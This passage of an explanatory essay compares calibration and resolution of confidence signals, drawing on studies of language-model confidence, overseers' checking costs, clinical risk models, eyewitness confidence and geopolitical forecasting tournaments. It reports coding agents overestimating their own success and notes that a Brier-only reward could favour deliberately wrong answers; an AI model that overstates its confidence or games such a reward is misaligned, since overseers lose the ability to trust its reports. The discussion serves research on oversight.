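| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.122 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

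The calibration errors partly reflect the rescaling of ratings to probabilities, since a rating of 7 out of 10 is not a claim to be right 70% of the time. The rescaling doesn't affect the resolution figures, which use the ratings only to sort the answers.

Gemini 3 Flash on the Standard tasks comes close to being a real example of model A. Its calibration error is among the lowest in the table, and its resolution is zero to three decimal places. Its confidence was too high by 0.102 on average, and the square of that, 0.010, accounts for all of its calibration error. Subtracting ten points from every rating would make Gemini almost perfectly calibrated, but the ratings would still not help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

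All six models were much more overconfident on the Hard tasks, yet all six also had higher resolution there. This is partly because a more even mix of right and wrong answers raises the maximum possible resolution. Claude got 28% of the Hard tasks right, which limited its resolution to at most 0.20, and it reached 22% of that maximum. Gemini got 52% right and reached 5% of its maximum. Calibration error was larger than resolution for all 12 models, so each would have had a better Brier score if it had always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence. On the Standard tasks, only GPT and Claude scored better than they would have with that constant confidence.

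Low resolution doesn't always mean a model lacks the information. On the Hard tasks, Gemini's effort ratings, reversed so that low effort predicts success, had a resolution of 0.052, more than four times that of its confidence ratings. Averaged over the 12 models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution of the seven ratings.

However, these figures pool tasks of very different difficulty. On the Standard tasks, average accuracy ranged from 4% for pronouncing Japanese characters to 94% for recognising what a speaker wants. A model that rated whole tasks as easy or hard could achieve good resolution without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within any task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may follow learned associations about which questions are easy, but they report that the ratings remained largely predictive after they controlled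 for outside judgments of difficulty.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions on spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. They report Brier scores as a measure of calibration, which hides a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and a human volunteer with internet access 0.105. Gemini got 82.7% of its answers right, so a constant confidence would have scored 0.143, and Gemini improved on that by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right, for which a constant would have scored 0.208, and improved on it by about half. Relative to their accuracy, the volunteer's confidence was much more useful. Some of that usefulness may again come from telling mathematics questions from unknowable ones.

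Coding agents do worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
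| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes, reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Its AUROC was still 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance with only 100 tasks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. That may be right for a manager who wants to know how many of next month's patches will fail, but an engineer deciding which patches to review would get almost no help from GPT's recalibrated estimates.

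A low calibration error can also lead developers to choose the wrong source of confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several methods on the same task. A language model used as a judge had one of the lowest expected calibration errors, 0.07, but its resolution of 0.029 was less than half that of the best method. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it was usually close to the models' overall accuracy of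 28%.

When a model states its confidence can matter as much as how it states it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.500 before it solved the problems and 0.791 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, with all three of their models discriminating slightly better before seeing a solution than after, perhaps because a plausible patch raises confidence even when it fails. Records of earlier attempts can add information that the model's own judgment lacks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.86 for a method that retrieves past experience.

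### What training changes

Developers can recalibrate a finished model with post-hoc scaling. Besides Platt scaling, they use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that neither method changes the order of the confidence values, so AUROC stays the same.

Recalibrating each group separately, by contrast, adds information about which group a case belongs to. Chen and colleagues do this for language models and report better Brier scores and lower grouping loss. If the model in the arithmetic-and-law example had given 0.8 to everything, recalibration by subject would have produced the 0.95 for arithmetic and the 0.65 for law. The pooled AUROC would have risen from 0.5 to 0.73, but every law answer would still have had the same confidence, so the law reviewer could not have used it to tell which answers were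 more likely to be wrong.

Changing the prompt can affect either calibration or resolution. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating their confidence. GPT's confidence fell by 0.11 on working solutions and 0.12 on failing ones, so the new prompt only made it more pessimistic. Claude's fell by 0.08 on working solutions and 0.16 on failing ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Overseers need changes like Claude's, which help them tell working solutions from failing ones, although with 100 tasks this one could be due to chance.

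Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward, can also change both calibration and resolution. A natural reward for honest confidence is the negative of the Brier penalty, −(f − y)². Model B would earn more than model A, so the reward favours resolution as well as calibration. Used alone, however, it also gives the maximum reward to a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding one point for each right answer removes this incentive to answer wrongly. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

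This reward doesn't guarantee that resolution will improve within a subject. If a model can't tell its right law answers from its wrong ones, it does best by giving its average accuracy in law as its confidence for every one. Training would then produce the model in the arithmetic-and-law example. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside calibration error to catch confidence that is calibrated but uninformative.

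An agent's confidence should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps an attempt has taken. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so this baseline can do well without any knowledge of the agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents with a Brier-based reward on simulated household tasks and makes this comparison. It is most informative at the start of a task, when length can't yet help predict the outcome. At that point, the untrained 7-billion-parameter agent, run without randomness, gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 on every task.

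A higher AUROC after training can also come from fewer errors instead of better judgment about the errors that remain. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 corrected 83% of Gemma 3's confident errors, but its confidence on the rest hardly fell, and its confidence averaged 91 on questions that only it got wrong. AUROC rose from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest dropped from 89 to 81. An overseer therefore has fewer errors to find with Gemma 4, while the errors that persist in Opus 4.5 are somewhat easier to spot.

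## What a confidence signal is worth to someone who must decide

There is a simple argument that overseers should care about resolution first. Confidence helps only if it changes what the overseer does. If a model reports the same confidence for every answer, the overseer has no reason to treat one answer differently from another, however well calibrated that confidence is. Anyone with a record of past answers can also correct miscalibrated confidence if it ranks the answers correctly, but relabelling can't add missing resolution. So a developer who can offer only calibration or resolution should offer resolution.

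*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) recounts that the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg made part of this argument in the early 1980s, when they pointed out that a calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful.

The argument is mostly sound, but each step has exceptions, which become visible once the overseer's choices have costs.

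### The checking rule

Suppose the overseer can either accept an answer or check it. A check costs 1 and always finds and repairs an error. An error that nobody catches costs L. Accepting an answer with confidence f has an expected cost of (1 − f)L, so checking is cheaper when (1 − f)L is greater than 1, or

1 − f > 1/L

At L = 3 the overseer should check any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and at L = 12 any answer with more than a one-in-twelve chance. Less reliable checks raise the threshold, which doubles if they catch only half of the errors.

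The table applies this rule to the 1,000 answers of models A to D from the discussion of the Brier score. The confidence levels are 0.8 for A, 0.9 and 0.4 for B, 0.99 and 0.70 for C, and 1.0 and 0.6 for D. The overseer treats each confidence level as the actual probability that the answer is correct.

| Model | Total cost at L = 3 | Total cost at L = 6 | Total cost at L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
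| B | 440 | 680 | 1,000 |
| C | 600 | 680 | 1,160 |
| D | 500 | 500 | 500 |

At L = 3, for example, A's overseer accepts every answer, because the 0.2 chance of error is below one third. The 200 errors then bring a loss of 3 each, or 600 in total. B's overseer checks the 200 doubtful answers, at a loss of 1 each, and misses 80 errors among the others, at a loss of 3 each, for a total of 440. An overseer who knew which answers were wrong would check only those 200, for a total loss of 200.

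C has the same resolution as B, but at L = 3 it saves nothing compared with A. A confidence of 0.70 implies a 0.30 chance of error, just below the threshold for checking, so the overseer accepts 200 answers of which 120 are wrong. At L = 12, C is worse than no signal. The overseer skips checking 800 answers because C gives them a confidence of 0.99, and the 80 errors among them cost 960. By L = 50, C costs 4,200, while A still costs 1,000. C remains worse than A until L exceeds 100. Above that, even a 1% chance of error justifies a check, so the overseer checks all of C's answers and the cost is the same as with A.

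At L = 6, by contrast, C's miscalibration does no harm, because both labels are on the correct side of the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a general version of this for risk scores that rise with the true rate. Such a score is as useful as any relabelling could make it if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold.

Resolution can also be worthless. B's two groups have error rates of 0.1 and 0.6. At L = 12, both are above the threshold, so the overseer checks everything, just as with A. If L is below 5/3, both are below the threshold, and the overseer accepts everything. B saves money only when L is between 5/3 and 10, and it saves most at L = 5, where it costs 600 and A costs 1,000. At that point the threshold equals the overall error rate, so checking and accepting would have the same expected cost for an overseer without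 a signal.

Even a constant confidence is useful to someone who is wrong about the model's accuracy. At L = 12, an overseer who believed the model was right 95% of the time would accept everything, for a total loss of 2,400. If the same overseer believed A's 0.8 instead, they would check everything, and the total loss would be 1,000. Calibration therefore reduces the loss by 1,400, and B's resolution would not reduce it further. However, a single test of the model's overall accuracy would have had the same benefit.

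### When the number of checks is fixed

Many overseers don't have time to check every answer that deserves it. If they can check only 200, an overseer with A has to choose at random and finds about 40 errors, while an overseer with B or C checks the 200 answers with the lower confidence and finds 120. C's labels are as good as B's for this purpose because the overseer uses only their order, so labels of 0.9999 and 0.9998 would work too.

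This holds only if all the confidence values come from the same source. Suppose the overseer puts B's and C's answers in one queue and has time for 400 checks. Both doubtful groups come first, and the overseer finds 240 errors. If C had labelled its doubtful group 0.95, B's answers at 0.9 would come ahead of it. The overseer would use 200 checks on answers that are wrong one time in ten, and would find 140 errors in total. Ranking answers from different models or subjects requires confidence values that mean the same thing in each.

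Someone also has to decide how many checks to pay for, and the threshold matters again for that decision. Whether it is worth going beyond 200 checks depends on how often the remaining 800 answers are wrong. B's labels imply a rate of one in ten, which is correct, while C's imply one in a hundred.

### Equal resolution, different value

B and D have the same resolution and Brier score, but they suit different overseers. At L = 3, B gives the lower total loss, 440 against 500, because it concentrates more of the errors in a small group. At L = 12, D gives the lower total loss, 500 against 1,000, because it identifies 500 answers that need no check. The losses are equal at L = 3.75. If the number of checks is fixed, the better choice depends on that number. With 200 checks, an overseer finds 120 errors using B and 80 using D, but with 500 checks, the overseer finds 150 using B and all 200 using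 D.

The Brier score misses this difference because it averages over thresholds. To see how, measure costs in units of a missed error, so that a check costs t = 1/L. If an answer's true chance of error is e and the model's confidence implies ê, the expected cost averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1 is ê²/2 + e(1 − ê). Averaging this over all the answers gives

average cost = (Brier score + error rate) / 2

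That is 0.18 for A and 0.16 for both B and D. Among equally accurate models, the one with the best Brier score therefore has the lowest expected loss for an overseer whose threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Few real overseers fit that description. It gives half of the weight to cases where a missed error is less than twice as bad as a check, and only a hundredth to cases where it is more than 100 times as bad, such as reviewing drug doses.

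*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes a similar reversal for a doctor who intervenes when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold. One calibrated system gives a probability of 0.5 to two thirds of the patients, 0 to a sixth and 1 to a sixth. Another gives about 0.21 to half of the patients and 0.79 to the other half. Both have a resolution of 1/12. The system with three levels is worth more if the threshold is 0.25 (0.292 against 0.269), but the system with two levels is worth more if the threshold is 0.5 (0.144 against 0.083).

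### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter comparison in the early 1950s. In Blackwell's sense, one signal is more informative than another if it is more useful for every decision problem (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Adding noise to a signal makes it less informative. For calibrated confidence about right and wrong answers, comparing the losses at every threshold is enough, because any more complicated decision is a combination of threshold decisions.

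B is more informative than A, because an overseer can recover A by ignoring the difference between B's groups. Neither B nor D is more informative than the other. Only D has a group that is free of errors, and only B has a group that is mostly wrong, so each supports some decision that the other cannot.

A fifth model, E, gives a confidence of 1.0 to 500 answers, all of them right, 0.73 to 300 answers, of which 220 are right, and 0.4 to 200 answers, of which 80 are right. Merging E's top two groups produces B, and merging its bottom two produces D. At every L, an overseer using E does exactly as well as with the better of B and D. Replacing B with E therefore helps some overseers and hurts none, while replacing B with D hurts those with an L between 5/3 and 3.75.

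Blackwell's ordering compares only calibrated signals, and it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, extend it to miscalibrated signals. For any two forecasters, they calculate the largest advantage one could have over the other in any decision, if the user takes the forecasts at face value. They scale the payoffs so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. In one example that supports the argument for resolution, a forecaster who is off by two percentage points on 1% of days, and exactly right on all the others, is at least as useful for every decision as one who always gives the calibrated long-run rate of 50%.

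Feng and colleagues then compared four language models, all well behind today's best, on forecasts of rain and the price of Bitcoin. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252), while Qwen-Plus had a slightly better expected calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's largest advantage over Qwen was 0.215, at a decision threshold of 0.65, and Qwen's largest over Gemini was 0.082, at a threshold of 0.23. Feng and colleagues prefer Gemini because its largest advantage is bigger, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 23% should prefer Qwen.

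Strict dominance was rare among their 60 pairs of models, but near-dominance was common. In more than 80% of the pairs, one model was never more than about 0.05 worse than the other, whatever the decision. A developer who doesn't know the users' thresholds can therefore often make a reasonable choice, although a loss of 0.05 per decision adds up over thousands of decisions.

### How easily miscalibration can be undone

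Correcting C's labels requires knowing which past answers were right, and an overseer who trusts C may never find out. At L = 12 this overseer accepts every answer labelled 0.99, and so discovers the errors among them only if they cause trouble later. Checking a random 100 of these answers would reveal the problem, since the label implies one error and the sample will contain about ten. The sample is worth checking even apart from what it reveals, because it takes 100 checks and repairs errors that would have caused a loss equal to 120 checks.

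It is easier to discover that 0.99 is too high than to discover which side of the threshold the true error rate is on. The error rate in this group is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.083, so the overseer would need to check about 1,300 answers before the gap was two standard errors wide. A wrong decision this close to the threshold does little harm, because accepting one of these answers costs 1.2 on average and checking it costs 1.

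The method of recalibration also matters. Feng and colleagues fitted six standard methods to 45% of their forecasts and tested them on the rest. In nearly half the cases, temperature scaling made the forecasts worse by more than 0.05 for at least one decision. Histogram binning, which replaces the forecasts in each bin with the observed rate, did so in about 30%. Temperature scaling can only push forecasts towards 0.5 or away from it, so it can't correct a model whose forecasts are all too high. The test is demanding, because a method can fail by harming a single decision even if it helps most others. Still, a lower calibration error after recalibration doesn't guarantee that every overseer is better off.

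If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about arithmetic, the overseer has to correct its confidence separately for each subject, which takes more past answers than a single correction would. It would take experiments to find out whether people make such corrections in their heads.

### What calibration guarantees

An overseer who takes calibrated confidence at face value never does worse than one who ignores it. If the confidence is miscalibrated, the extra loss per answer averages at most L × ECE, where ECE is the expected calibration error. This limit holds because a misstated confidence changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the stated and the true chance of error, and the extra loss is then at most L times the gap between them. C's ECE is 0.132, which at L = 3 allows an extra loss of up to 396 per 1,000 answers. The actual extra loss is 160, the difference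 between C's 600 and B's 440. Hu and Wu (2024) proved a general version of this limit for all decisions, which Feng and colleagues tighten slightly. AUROC provides no such limit, since it is 0.75 for both B and C despite their different losses.

Medical researchers have studied this problem closely, because doctors often act when a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold. They measure the value of a risk model by its net benefit:

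net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

Here w is the odds at the threshold. For a threshold of 20% the odds are 1 to 4, so one detected cancer counts as much as four false alarms. A doctor who would perform up to five biopsies to find one cancer would use this threshold. The rule is the same as the checking rule with L = 5, where a check that finds an error gains 4 and a wasted check loses 1. Researchers compare a model's net benefit with the net benefit of treating every patient and of treating none, just as the table compares C with A.

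Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients with accurate risk estimates, then distorted the estimates without changing their order, so AUROC stayed the same. Miscalibration reduced net benefit, and some of the distorted models did worse than treating everyone or no one. This happened when a model understated risk and the threshold was below the overall rate of disease, or when it overstated risk and the threshold was above that rate. C at L = 12 meets the first condition, because it puts the chance of error at 1% when it is really 10%, and the threshold of 8.3% is below the overall error rate of 20%. Net benefit fell less when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the overall rate.

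Estimates that were too close to the overall rate never made a model harmful, because such an estimate lies, at least roughly, between the overall rate and the true rate for its group. If the estimate and the overall rate are on opposite sides of the threshold, the true rate must be on the estimate's side, so any change the estimate makes to the decision is an improvement. For instance, if B labelled its groups 0.85 and 0.60, it would do exactly as well as it does now at L = 3, 6 and 12. At L = 2 this underconfidence would waste information and remove B's advantage over A, but B would never do worse than A. Overconfidence, by contrast, can lead to worse decisions than having no information.

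Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation doesn't help if the tissue is benign. A model developed on 150 Norwegian patients predicted which nodes were benign. Among 315 patients in Indiana, its AUROC was 0.77, down from 0.85, and its estimates were too extreme. The model did worse than one of the default policies at thresholds up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm, but the correction was based on the same Indiana patients, so it looks better than it would on new ones.

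*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* points out that a model's net benefit can also fall below that of a default policy by chance in a particular sample. Miscalibration may matter less for choosing between models than for using one. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration reduced the net benefit of each model but had little effect on the difference between models with similar miscalibration.

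### What jurors and policymakers need from eyewitnesses

Courts face the same distinction when a witness picks a suspect out of a line-up and says how sure they are. For years researchers measured the value of that confidence by its correlation with accuracy, which was usually low. Courts in several American states concluded that jurors should give confidence little or no weight. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) quotes a brief to one court that put the average correlation between "little more than 0 and .29".

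Confidence can be reliable even when its correlation with accuracy is low. Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, credits Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) with showing that the correlation can vary widely even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 950 witnesses are 90% sure and 50 are 50% sure, and each group is right exactly that often. The correlation is only 0.27 because nearly all the witnesses give the same number, but a juror who hears "90% sure" can still rely on that figure.

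Mickes argues that jurors and policymakers need different measures. A juror has one identification to judge, and needs to know how often witnesses as confident as this one are right. A policymaker choosing a line-up procedure needs to know how well witnesses using it can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Suppose identifications made with at least 70% confidence are right 90% of the time under two procedures, but for every 1,000 witnesses, one procedure produces 300 such identifications and the other 150. The juror has no reason to care which procedure the police used, but the policymaker should choose the one that produces 300.

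Mickes found this pattern in an earlier experiment in which people saw a stranger for either 5 or 90 seconds. Those who had the longer view were better at telling the stranger from other people, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But confident identifications were about equally accurate after either view, because people who had seen less were less often confident. An organisation choosing between two AI models is like the policymaker, and a reviewer judging one answer is like the juror. The parallel is inexact because Mickes's measure for policymakers concerns how well witnesses recognise the guilty, which depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

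The juror's figure also depends on how often the police have the right person. In the experiments, the culprit is typically in half of the line-ups. Suppose confident identifications are 90% accurate under those conditions. If the culprit is in only a quarter of the line-ups and witnesses behave the same way, accuracy falls to 75%, even though the witnesses are just as able to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. The testicular cancer model had a similar problem when it moved from a group in which 52% of patients had benign tissue to one in which 27% did.

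Wixted and Wells conclude that confidence is highly informative, but only when the police record it at the first identification and run the line-up fairly. Telling mistaken witnesses that they picked the suspect raises their confidence by about one standard deviation. It has less effect on witnesses who were right, so it makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy". By the trial in 1985 she was certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Her first statement would have been a useful warning to the jury.

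Researchers still disagree about how reliable high-confidence identifications are when the witness had a poor view of the crime. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* discusses a reanalysis of real police line-ups by Giacona and colleagues. When witnesses had had a good view, about 87% of their high-confidence identifications were of the suspect rather than an innocent filler, compared with 71% when they had had a poor view. That suggests jurors should consider the witness's view as well as their confidence. But the paper questions the relevance of this measure, because it counts how often witnesses chose the police's suspect, whereas a juror needs to know how often the chosen suspect was guilty.

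## What forecasting tournaments show about the two qualities

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran four tournaments in which people estimated the probabilities of world events. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) reports more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts, which makes the tournaments one of the largest records of scored probability forecasts.

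Five university groups competed. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. It tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance. Questions stayed open for three to four months on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. Each forecaster's score was the Brier score averaged over days and then over questions.

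One group, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year. Its forecasters were well-educated volunteers who received $150 or $250 a year regardless of their accuracy. They saw their Brier scores and competed for places on leaderboards.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments inside the tournament, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year,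 it put the top 2%, 60 people known as "superforecasters", in five elite teams.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores use Brier's original formula, so they run from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
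| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved calibration and resolution in both years. The evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < 0.001 each year) than for calibration (p = 0.04 and just under 0.05). Teams had better resolution in both years and better calibration in the second. Superforecasters beat trained team members on both qualities, and Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to resolution.

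Some of that resolution probably came from effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6, so their probabilities reflected more recent news. But they were already well ahead in the first week, when there had been little time to update. The experiment can't show how much being on an elite team helped, because Mellers and colleagues chose the members for their skill instead of assigning them at random.

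Small samples also affect these comparisons. Forecasters answered only 48 questions on average in the first year and 65 in the second, few enough for luck to inflate each person's measured resolution. Team members answered fewer questions than people working alone, which may have inflated the teams' results slightly more. Superforecasters answered 95, so luck should have inflated theirs less.

### How overconfident the forecasters were

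Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, leaving out the superforecasters. They treated the outcome each person thought most likely as that person's answer, and the probability given to it as their confidence. They report overconfidence of 3% in the abstract, but in the detailed results confidence averaged 65.4% and 63.3% of the answers were right, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. In an earlier review of mostly laboratory studies, the average gap was 9 points.

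| Condition | Average confidence | Answers right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork by raising accuracy. Both reduce overconfidence, but only teamwork gave readers many more right answers.

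The gap is small on average but large at the top of the scale. Forecasters claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Timing explains part of this. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open and about 90% in the last fifth, because people made bold early forecasts and didn't revise them.

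A reader who acts only on near-certain forecasts would therefore face an error much larger than 2.1 points. Suppose the loss from a missed error equals the effort of 12 checks. Accepting a "certain" forecast without checking it then has an expected loss of 0.16 × 12, or 1.92 checks, compared with 1 for checking it.

### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Professional analysts made the opposite mistake. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had written over about six years. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and outside experts later recorded what had happened.

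The Brier score was 0.074, on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty was 0.240, resolution 0.182 and calibration error 0.016, so the forecasts achieved 76% of the maximum possible resolution. The AUROC for separating events that happened from those that did not was 0.94, and it was higher for senior analysts (0.951) than for junior ones (0.909). These figures exclude about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Including those cases with partial outcomes raised the Brier score to 0.090. The analysts chose what to forecast, whereas IARPA picked questions for their difficulty, so the results don't show that the analysts were better than the tournament's volunteers.

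Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected it by pushing every probability f away from 0.5:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, 0.75 becomes 0.92 and 0.25 becomes 0.08. Calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. Resolution stayed at 0.182 because the formula keeps the nine levels separate and in order, so the Brier score dropped to about 0.060. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another value on the analysts' own scale, lowered calibration error almost as much, to 0.0021.

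Mandel and Barnes chose the value of a using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so new forecasts would probably benefit less. They also warn against applying the correction to another agency without studying its record, and point out that policymakers who already adjust for the analysts' caution would end up correcting twice. The simpler version turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.1 into 0, so a reader facing large losses who took those values literally would not prepare for the exceptions.

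Predicting events is also different from knowing which predictions are wrong. An analyst who gives 0.1 to things that don't happen and 0.9 to things that do has excellent resolution for events. But if all of those calls are equally likely to be right, the numbers have no resolution for an overseer choosing which to check.

The Canadian analysts' probabilities were very informative about what would happen, but by the Brier score they added almost nothing about which of the analysts' calls were wrong. If a forecast of 0.1 counts as a call that the event won't happen, made with a confidence of 0.9, about 94% of the calls were right. The squared errors stay the same, so the Brier score is still 0.074, but the uncertainty term falls to 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.056. Someone who gave every call a confidence of 0.94 would have scored 0.056, which is better than the analysts did. Perfect recalibration would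 have brought the analysts only to 0.058, which matches 0.056 apart from rounding.

The little they added could still matter at some thresholds. Judging by the fitted correction, events rated 0.75 happened roughly nine times in ten, and events rated 0.9 almost always happened. An overseer who checks anything with more than a one-in-twelve chance of error would check the 0.9 forecasts if they took them at face value, but not if they applied the correction.

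### Bias, information and noise

Training, teamwork and selection could improve forecasts by reducing bias, increasing information or reducing noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divide forecasting error into these three sources in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a systematic tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Information is how closely the signals a forecaster uses follow the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

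Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. A second forecaster sees one of the two tosses and an unrelated toss, and mistakes these for the two that count. This forecaster says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Both forecasters have the same relevant information and both average 0.25, the true rate, so neither is biased, but the second is noisy because its forecasts also depend on the unrelated toss.

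Murphy's terms show what the noise does:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one relevant toss | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Also sees an unrelated toss | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.250 |

Noise damages both calibration and resolution. Two thirds of the harm here is calibration error, which relabelling the forecasts could remove. The other third is lost resolution, because the forecast of 0 now covers both cases with no chance and cases with an even chance.

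Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical version of this model to the tournament data and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to counter bias. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), they report that simple averaging of forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since people who knew would correct for them. It also assumes that the hidden signals behind forecasts and outcomes follow a normal distribution.

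### What verbal grades lose

Intelligence reports usually express probability in words. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which recounts this episode, also measures how much accuracy a coarse scale would lose even if readers understood it perfectly. The researchers replaced each of 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with the midpoint of its grade. With three grades, for example, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became. The official scale is the one the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which has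 seven grades, with narrower ones at the two ends.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Official seven grades | Seven equal grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
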